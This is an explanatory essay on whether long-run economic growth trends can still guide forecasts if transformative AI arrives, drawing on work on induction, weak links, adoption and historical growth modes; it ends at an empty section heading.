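# Can historical trends still guide forecasts if transformative AI could break them?

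## What trend extrapolation is and how AI could defeat it

Trend extrapolation means fitting a pattern to past data and extending it to forecast the future. For example, incomes per person in rich countries have grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, so many forecasters expect similar growth in coming decades. Most measures of human wellbeing have improved for two centuries, so many people expect them to keep improving. Both expectations are now disputed because of artificial intelligence. If AI systems take over much of the work and research that people have done until now, the causes of the old trends may stop operating as they did, and past data may then be a poor guide.

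If income per person starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, it will be 100 × 1.02^t after t years. On an ordinary chart, this curve gets steeper over time. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, it is a straight line, because the logarithm of income, log 100 + t × log 1.02, rises by the same amount each year. Solving 1.02^t = 2 shows that income doubles about every 35 years, so it reaches about 400 after 70 years and 1,950 after 150. A forecaster extrapolates by extending the line and reading off income in a later year.

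Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, plot US output per person since 1820 on a logarithmic scale and get a nearly straight line. They add that such growth is "not a fact of nature" but has held in particular countries over a particular period, and that a chart of the whole world since 1500 curves upward instead.

Trend extrapolation can mean inferring future growth in output and technology from past growth, or inferring future gains in wellbeing from past gains. People often make both inferences, but a person could accept one and reject the other. Trammell and Korinek find that, in most of the economic models they review, AI that substitutes for workers speeds up growth and also lowers the fraction of output that goes to wages. Output could then grow rapidly while people who depend on wages gain little. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research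 Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, accordingly list economic growth and human well-being as separate research problems.

### Why a past regularity counts as evidence

Philosophers questioned whether the past is a reliable guide to the future long before AI, and they call this the problem of induction. Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, gave the problem its classic statement. He found no argument that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot supply one, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot supply one either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be "conformable to the past". Russell (1912), in *On Induction*, gave the problem its best-known illustration, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.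 Each feeding added to the evidence that another would follow, so that evidence was strongest on the day the chicken died.

Hume's problem by itself does not help anyone choose between forecasts, because it applies to the sunrise as much as to economic output. Philosophers have not settled it either. *The Problem of Induction* by Henderson surveys many attempted solutions and notes that a significant number of philosophers think there is none. In practice, knowledge of causes separates good extrapolations from bad ones. Russell observes that people asked to defend their belief in tomorrow's sunrise will appeal to the laws of motion. Those laws have far more evidence behind them than the run of past sunrises, and we can use them to work out what would prevent the next one, such as a collision with a large body. The chicken had no comparable explanation for its meals. Someone who knew why the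 farmer kept chickens could have made a better forecast than the chicken, even after watching for only one day.

In Russell's other example, a man who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white. If he then learns that colour varies a great deal within many species, he should become less confident, although he has still never seen a black swan. New knowledge about the process can weaken a prediction even when no observation has contradicted it.

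A past regularity supports a prediction only if there is reason to think that its causes persist. Doubters, too, need to name a cause of the trend and give a reason to expect that cause to change. The chicken story alone isn't enough, because anyone can tell it against any forecast.

### Three ways a trend can fail

A regime is a period in which the same causes produce the same trend. A structural break, or break, is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, so that a pattern fitted to older data no longer holds. A recession followed by a full recovery is not a break.

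The simplest way a trend forecast can fail is through a lasting change in the growth rate. If growth in the economy above rises from 2 to 3 percent and stays there, income reaches 134 after ten years, compared with a forecast of 122 from the old trend. After 35 years it reaches 281, compared with a forecast of 200. Forecasters call this a location shift because the average that the growth rate returns to has moved.

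A trend can also fail through a jump in level. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent but income rises once, at the start, by an extra 10 percent. After ten years income is again 134, so that figure alone can't distinguish a jump from a change in growth rate. After 35 years, however, it is only 220. A forecaster who missed the jump stays wrong by the same 10 percent, while the error from missing a change in growth rate gets larger every year.

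In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) sees an example of each in American economic history. He treats the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in level and the oil price shock of 1973 as the start of a flatter slope. He argues that these are the only shocks whose effects lasted, if one accepts that both came from outside the normal process.

Finally, the process behind a trend can end. The chicken's meals stopped along with the arrangement that had produced them, and no adjustment to the slope or height of a fitted line would have captured that. If machines did all the work and research, an economy might still grow, perhaps even at 2 percent. But the human process that produced the old 2 percent would be over, and the new rate would need its own explanation.

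Forecasts about AI range widely across these possibilities. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. Acemoglu's figure is a small jump in level, equal to about one ordinary year of growth in income per person, and would barely show on a long-run chart. Growth of 30 percent a year would be a change of pace larger than any in the record of world output.

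Part of this spread comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, argues that because growth has sped up before, in some cases into double digits, there is some chance that it will do so again. The economist Matt Clancy compares AI to electricity, the chemical revolution and the computer, which transformed the material world while US growth stayed at around 2 percent. Both describe the history correctly but disagree about which part of it AI belongs to.

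*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes from disputes like this that disagreement about AI's future is fundamentally philosophical and depends on the time frame people adopt and the shape they think history has. That seems partly right. The growth data cannot determine which reference class to use, but forecasters can use evidence to examine what caused the growth in each past case and whether AI would act on the same causes.

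### Why AI is a candidate for a break

The term transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016) defines it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a high bar, and the computer may well not meet it, despite its effects. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

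Because the definition refers to effects, it is close to a truism that transformative AI would break some trends. The substantive claim is that AI with certain abilities would have effects on that scale. Karnofsky therefore adds a more detailed definition, with two main routes. AI might do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Or it might do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. (He also allows for AI-based surveillance or weapons with an impact of the same size.)

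Explosive growth, a narrower idea, means economic growth about ten times faster than today's. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at 30 percent a year for world output, which would double the world economy every two to three years instead of every twenty to thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also use 30 percent but measure it against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count. Other authors use a threshold of 15 percent.

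The argument that AI could produce such growth starts from the standard economic account, in which output comes from capital (machines, buildings, computers) and workers. Investment can multiply machines but not workers, so each new machine adds less because there are too few people to use it, and the growth in output per person that comes from adding machines fades away. Incomes have kept rising because technology has made each worker more productive. If AI can do what workers do, investment can multiply labour too, and the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

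Erdil and Besiroglu estimate what it would take for an economy that invests in both machines and AI workers to grow by more than 30 percent a year without any technological progress. The answer depends on the cost of an AI worker and the share of output that the economy saves. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and the hardware prices of the time, they calculate that each AI worker would need roughly $15,000 of computing equipment. At that price, a saving rate of about 20 percent is enough, which is in line with what Western countries have historically saved. The calculation assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does and can stand in for an average American worker, but cheap hardware does not guarantee either.

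Research is the other human input. People discovered the technologies that raised productivity, and if AI can make such discoveries, growth can feed on itself. Higher output pays for more AI systems to do research, and their ideas raise output further. If this loop is strong enough, growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning its rate rises as the economy gets larger and each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists have also begun to model partial automation. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column published in World Commerce Review, starts from a case in which AI performs only 20 percent of the tasks that workers used to do in each sector, including research.

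The gains in wellbeing came from the same two inputs. Human research produced vaccines and better crops, and most people have obtained a share of rising output through wages. So AI bears on both inferences from the past, though not necessarily in the same direction.

Even transformative AI might not break historical trends. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a shift from an economy limited by human intelligence to one where intelligence is abundant. But they also report work by the economist Ben Jones on what would still be slow in such an economy: physical experiments, regulatory approval, and people's readiness to adopt new things. For example, a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for its cell cultures to grow. Economists call tasks like these weak links when production requires all of them,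 because the slowest one then limits total output.

### Forecasting a change that has no trend line

Karnofsky (2021), in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, explains why it is hard to predict when AI might break historical trends by extrapolating AI progress itself. One can forecast when world population will reach 10 billion by extending the existing trend, because population is measurable and has been growing for a long time. Karnofsky regards extrapolation from a long-running trend as one of the better forecasting methods, but there is no annual index of how transformative AI has become to extrapolate from.

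Karnofsky doubts that plotting AI capabilities would work, because machines do not acquire abilities in the order people do. Computers played chess at a superhuman level long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. He also found that AI researchers disagreed radically about which results were impressive, so any measure of capability would be disputed.

His alternative is to extrapolate underlying factors, such as the size and cost of AI models, and to argue separately about what happens when they reach a certain point. For example, water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212 can predict that it will boil if it keeps warming. Similarly, in January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and no overflowing hospitals, but the case count was growing exponentially, and some people inferred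 from that growth what might follow.

The examples are good ones, but their thresholds were known from experience. People have boiled water many times, and epidemics had filled hospitals before. No one has seen an economy pass the point at which AI becomes transformative, so forecasters have to estimate that threshold from theory. This is where the method is weakest, because an error in the threshold can move the forecast by decades even if the trend holds.

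Karnofsky's approach also complicates a test from Makrehchi (2025), whose *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* gives five signs for judging whether AI still fits the pattern of earlier technologies. The first is forecastability. Makrehchi counts AI as continuous with the past as long as simple rules relating an AI model's scale to its performance keep working. That may be fair for AI as a field of engineering, but steady progress in AI could still lead to an abrupt change in the economy, just as water heats steadily until it boils. Two of his other signs, whether AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight and whether computing power, energy and data still limit them, are closer to the causes that matter for growth.

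People who expect a break can also rely too heavily on a trend line. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams in 1904 built a general "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Coal output had been doubling, but he extended the law to thought based on his belief that thought advances as regularly as bodies obey the laws of motion.

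## The view that growth will stay near its long-run trend

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares this record with the inventions of the same period. Thomas Edison was beginning his experiments with electric light in the 1870s. Fifty years later electricity had changed factories and city life, and antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Income fell well below this trend in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War, but no invention seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

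Many of these were general-purpose technologies, meaning they spread through the whole economy, and some also automated part of research. Anyone who had heard about them in advance would have had a decent argument for expecting a break in the trend. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper within about fifty years. A forecaster who ignored this news and extended the growth trend would have done better than one who predicted mass unemployment and an unrecognisable economy, though that prediction would have seemed reasonable at the time.

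In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that the great inventions may be what kept growth from slowing down. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) describe how an invention like the light bulb speeds up productivity growth only until everyone has it. Over a long period, a series of such inventions looks like a steady trend. AI could therefore be a very large invention and still do no more than keep growth at 2 percent for another few decades.

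The 150-year record is weaker evidence about AI than its length suggests, though. It includes only a handful of technologies on the scale of electricity, so it offers few tests of whether a new technology can change the trend, and all of those technologies left most of the thinking to people. Jones makes a similar point in the journal version of the essay, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. Earlier machines took over physical work and a few narrow mental tasks, which made human intelligence more valuable, but a machine that could do every mental task might not. (Jones finished the essay as a Stanford professor and has worked for the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026.) The record also begins in 1870, after growth had sped up from much lower rates.

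So the trend needs an explanation that would still apply to AI. The best one available is that weak links limit production.

### How weak links limit growth

The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Better engines would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer used the idea in a 1993 model of economic development, and Jones and Tonetti use it to study automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, which they mark as preliminary. They issued a newer version in November.

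They treat production as a long list of tasks and combine them with this function:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or higher, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, total output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task, however plentiful the others are.

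The case σ = 1/2 is easy to work out by hand because the function becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. The times for the steps of a job add up in the same way when each step follows the last. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to write a report and half an hour to check it, and so finishes one report an hour. If software starts writing the reports instantly, the analyst still has to check them, and so finishes two an hour no matter how much more the software improves.

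In this example, writing took up half the time, so eliminating it doubled output. Jones and Tonetti derive the general rule. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, and machines begin to do those tasks in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). When s is small and σ is 1/2, the percentage gain is almost equal to s. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the US about 2 percent richer. The table shows the result for software and for all mental work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP.

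| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

A lot depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They give two kinds of evidence for a low value. Economists have often estimated how easily capital can replace labour in the economy as a whole, and almost always find an elasticity below 1. The average in one review of these studies is 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. In the model, these estimates are upper limits for σ because they include firms' ability to move whole tasks from people to machines.

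The other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their budgets on it. But the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. As expected with a σ below 1, computing became so cheap that its share fell even though computers are now everywhere.

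The same logic can apply within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. In slides from May 2026, Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

Jones and Tonetti present the gains in the table as a warm-up to their forecasts, which come from a model in which the set of automated tasks keeps growing. The warm-up calculations leave everything else in the economy unchanged, so people who lose mental work to AI do not move to the remaining tasks, and AI does not speed up research. Relaxing either assumption would make the gains larger.

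### How automation produced the growth of the past

In this larger model, either people or machines can do any given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a worker, so at first it saves nothing. It gains later because machines keep improving, while people get better at a particular task slowly, if at all. For example, Jones and Tonetti say that a college graduate without a computer would probably be little better at writing essays today than in 1950.

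They estimate that in the US private business sector since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kinds of task. At that pace, a machine that only matches a worker today will be about twice as productive as the worker in twenty years. The share of tasks that machines do rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year.

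Growth depended both on machines improving and on machines taking on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on new tasks, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extraordinarily good at the work they already did in 1950, but the remaining work would have limited overall productivity.

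This gives the 2 percent trend a cause, which an extrapolation needs. However, one of the key measurements is fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines did in each decade by having ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as the tool reported, the lower bound on the machines' annual advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The explanation of what drove past growth depends on the exact figure, as do the simulations built on it, but the idea that weak links limit growth does not.

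### Where the simulations lead

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and research, in which new ideas also let machines take over more tasks. They compare this loop to a flywheel, and weak links slow it down.

In one version, AI continues the pattern of automation seen across the private economy since 1950. Growth in income per person then rises gradually, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. For anyone planning a pension or a government budget, extending the old trend would be a good approximation for decades.

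The other version supposes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so growth would speed up until the model no longer applied and some limit outside it, such as energy or land, took over. The timing is sensitive to details of the calibration. In Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13 percent in a similar case, which assumes that Moore's Law (the steady improvement of computer chips) applies to everything.

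Both versions predict that growth will depart from 2 percent. Even when AI merely continues past patterns, growth speeds up for at least the next fifty years, and what happens later depends on the last few tasks left to automate. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about those tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve in the model. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth climbs towards 19 percent a year. These three futures look the same on a chart for the next 75 years, so even a forecaster with good data for that whole period could not tell which one was coming.

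The slow version is also closer to an explosion than its modest numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate in the long run, and above 1 it keeps accelerating. The measure is 0.95 for the private economy as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. They also give a rough formula for it:

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

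The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. The formula reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75 percent, and the historical rate was 1.7 percent. A slight increase would push the economy past the threshold for explosive growth, but growth would still take many decades to speed up because the feedback loop is so weak near the threshold.

In his slides, Jones says AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. So his work supports using the trend to forecast the next few decades, but it isn't an argument that the trend will last.

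### What double-digit growth would require

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, defend a similar position without assuming that AI will progress slowly. They think the explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. They also agree that ordinary growth theory allows double-digit growth, since a textbook model produces it with unremarkable-looking numbers once machines can replace labour. But they claim that the real economy will not meet the conditions for such growth within the next 10 to 15 years.

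They list five conditions. First, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, including hospitals and building sites as well as software firms. Second, people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. This is the weak-links argument from the buyer's side. If a sector accounts for 2 percent of spending, doubling its output in a year adds about 2 percentage points to GDP growth, and its share of spending tends to shrink as its prices fall. Buyers then spend more on things machines can't fully produce, such as messy jobs, services customers want from a person, and goods that need scarce materials.

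Someone would also have to buy all the new output, and firms would have to invest in producing it, which might not happen if many households lose their wages. AI would have to avoid causing cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. It would also have to automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively.

Moll and Imas say that all five conditions must hold, which would make rapid growth unlikely even if each were fairly probable by itself. This is probably too strict. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation reached growth above 30 percent a year with no technological progress, so not every model requires explosive research. The conditions are also not independent, since an AI that could automate most research could probably help automate many other jobs. Still, anyone forecasting double-digit growth should explain how the economy would meet the other four conditions,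 and many of the AI company predictions that Moll and Imas quote consist of a single number.

They also recommend thinking about future income levels rather than growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They expect most people to find these levels implausible and to lower their forecasts. The check is useful, but it only shows which numbers seem strange to people now. Someone in 1870 might well have dismissed the almost twentyfold rise in income that 2 percent growth has since produced.

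Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, and they note that only the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches double digits. People cite Moll and Imas against forecasts of explosive growth, but the two economists' own baseline is more than twice the historical rate and would itself be a break from the trend. At 4.5 percent a year, an income of 100 grows to 194 after 15 years, compared with 135 on the old trend.

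### How long adoption takes

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long time may pass between AI becoming able to do a job and people using it for that job. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. In their view, only adoption changes the economy, and its speed depends on habits, institutions and laws, which better AI does not automatically make change faster. A "normal" technology can still be important. They count electricity and the internet as normal because both changed the world over decades while people kept control of them.

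Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. According to *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Jones offers self-driving cars as a more recent case. Research vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence agency DARPA in 2005, and more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers.

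In *AI in 2040*, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, one speaker replies that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and has so far not met the roadblocks people expected. This reply has some merit, because electricity needed power stations, wires and new buildings, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. But widespread use does not necessarily raise output. An office that gives everyone an AI assistant but keeps its old procedures may gain little, like the factory that had only swapped its engine.

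AI had no large visible effect on US output in late 2026. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment was imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the estimate to 0.6 percent. These figures cover the effects of AI spending and shareholder wealth. Furman believes that AI is also beginning to make workers more productive, but considers the signs small and debatable. The small effect on output is consistent with slow adoption and is evidence against the idea that the whole economy has already started to behave like the computer industry, since growth in that simulation is above 4 percent from the beginning. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when most forecasters who expect explosive growth think it will arrive.

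### One formula, two forecasts

Economists who expect growth to stay near its trend disagree about how much AI will add to it. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the inputs each side used.

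| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving where firms use AI | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The formula multiplies the four inputs. With Acemoglu's numbers, firms profitably use AI on tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP (20 percent times 23 percent), and they save about a quarter of the labour costs there. With Aghion and Bunel's numbers, those tasks are worth 30 percent of GDP and the savings are larger. No single disagreement explains the tenfold gap. Their inputs differ by factors of about 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, and multiplying moderate differences gives a very large one. (The result refers to total factor productivity, which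 is output relative to labour and capital combined. The effect on GDP is larger, because higher productivity also encourages investment.)

Both estimates rest on judgements made in 2024 about what AI could do and what it would cost, not on extending a trend. At least the first two inputs should rise as AI improves. Even so, Aghion and Bunel's higher figure is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, a welcome increase but too small to mark a new era of growth.

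The formula limits how large a result it can give, whatever the inputs. If AI affected every task, was profitable everywhere and eliminated the whole cost of labour, the product would equal labour's share, which is 57 percent in Aghion and Bunel's version. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.6 percent a year. The formula also has no term for AI that speeds up research. It can help estimate a moderate effect, but a small result is no evidence against explosive growth, because the formula leaves out the mechanisms that would cause it.

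### Whether past automation resembles AI

Jones and Tonetti's model does include those mechanisms, so the main objection is to its data. They set the pace of automation from the experience of 1950 to 2023, or from the computer industry in the decades before 2017. If AI automates tasks differently, neither period is the right guide.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey was responding to an earlier draft in which output was just 4 percent higher by 2040, but the criticisms apply to later drafts too. One is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks because removing one can be very profitable. That seems right,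 but companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the measured pace of automation already reflects it. The objection works only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be.

Coey's point about research is harder to answer. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI systems faster than anything else improves. It also assumes that the link between research spending and new ideas will stay the same. AI might change that link by helping scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments, though Coey calls the evidence for this early and anecdotal. If the link does change, its new strength cannot be estimated from past data, and the simulated growth may be too slow even if the simulations treat weak links correctly.

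People may also get better at the remaining tasks by working with AI. In the model, each task goes to either people or AI, whichever is cheaper, and people get 0.5 percent better each year at the tasks they keep, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection". Coey suggests that many bottleneck tasks may instead become joint work, in which better AI makes the person more productive. A nurse with an excellent AI diagnostic assistant, for example, might improve much faster than 0.5 percent a year. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

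Another reply, on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the model's logic but disputes the dates. It predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring an old building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The reply predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Production would still have weak links, such as the supply of energy, but human labour would no longer be one of them, so the value of σ for human tasks would not matter very much.

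The blog is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. Its evidence about robots is weaker. It relies mainly on a chart from the research organisation METR, which shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and on similar results from other tests, but these all measure mental work on computers. The blog itself extends the results to wiring and nursing, based on a few studies of robot dexterity and the view that only ordinary hardware engineering remains.

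Models that predict rapid growth from partial automation often do so because they leave out weak links. In the model from the World Commerce Review column, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent produces explosive growth. But that model sets σ at 1, so slow human tasks cannot become a bottleneck, and its creators acknowledge that a model with bottlenecks would behave differently. A forecaster who finds the evidence from computers persuasive should give the 13 percent figure little weight.

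Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, simulates how investment in computing power leads to more capable AI, how many tasks that AI can do, and how this affects output and further investment. The pace of automation in the model therefore depends on how much computing power people buy, not on the rate since 1950. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that Epoch AI thinks growth could exceed 20 percent a year once certain preconditions are met. The model does not assume that AI will resemble past automation, but it must assume how much computing power it takes to automate each kind of task, which nobody has yet been able to observe for most physical work.

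The pace of automation is easier to check. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in the whole economy, and about 4 percent in the computer industry. For Bayesian Investor to be right, machines would have to become able to do nearly all the tasks that matter for growth within a few years. Repeating the count in 2028 or 2030, preferably with a more reliable method than asking a chatbot, could show whether the rate had left its historical range well before GDP figures did.

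## The view that growth has changed pace before and can again

On a logarithmic scale, the world economy since 1950 looks like a straight line, and extending it gives future growth of a few percent a year. A chart that starts in 5000 BC has no such line to extend, because it climbs slowly for most of its width and then turns almost vertical. Karnofsky shows the two charts together in *This Can't Go On* and points out that they use the same data.

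According to Davidson, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next interval had shortened by the same factor, growth would have reached 30 percent around 1940, but it still has not. The long record is therefore good evidence that growth can speed up, but poor evidence about when it will.

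The choice of historical period may also affect experts' forecasts. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and gave them no information about earlier acceleration or AI. Davidson would rely more on recent data for near-term forecasts, because those data are better, and more on the long record for forecasts to 2100.

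Karnofsky uses arithmetic to show that steady growth has to end eventually. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years becomes about 3 × 10^70 times as large. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky can imagine this, but only with changes far more radical than any in human history. He expects growth to stop, speed up until it reaches some limit, or end in a catastrophe.

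This is a good argument against 2 percent growth forever, but a weak one against 2 percent growth this century, which would make the economy only about seven times as large. Explosive growth would reach the same limits sooner, so it could only be brief. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20.

### A series of growth modes

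One way to extrapolate the long record is to divide it into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits such a model to estimates of world output since 2 million BC. The figures below come from the version Hanson prefers in his May 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
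|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's interpretation, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually outgrows the rest. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply because the two competed for land and labour. The transition from farming to industry has been slow because the two helped each other, and its midpoint in the model is 2020.

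The world economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson considers a case where the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BC and 2040.

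Hanson tested the approach by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. A simpler version, which adds the modes together, predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The version in the table predicted only 22-fold growth. These results are respectable, but they show only how well the model projects a mode that has already begun, and nobody has tested whether it can predict a new one.

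The forecast of a new growth mode rests on two past transitions and a looser comparison with the growth of animal brains. The forecast doubling time has also changed a lot between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put it between one month and four years, while another version of the main paper gives it in days. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also partly a forecast, since world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson's work gives a reason to take another change of pace seriously, but the forecast that output will double every few weeks deserves little confidence.

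### How growth can feed on itself

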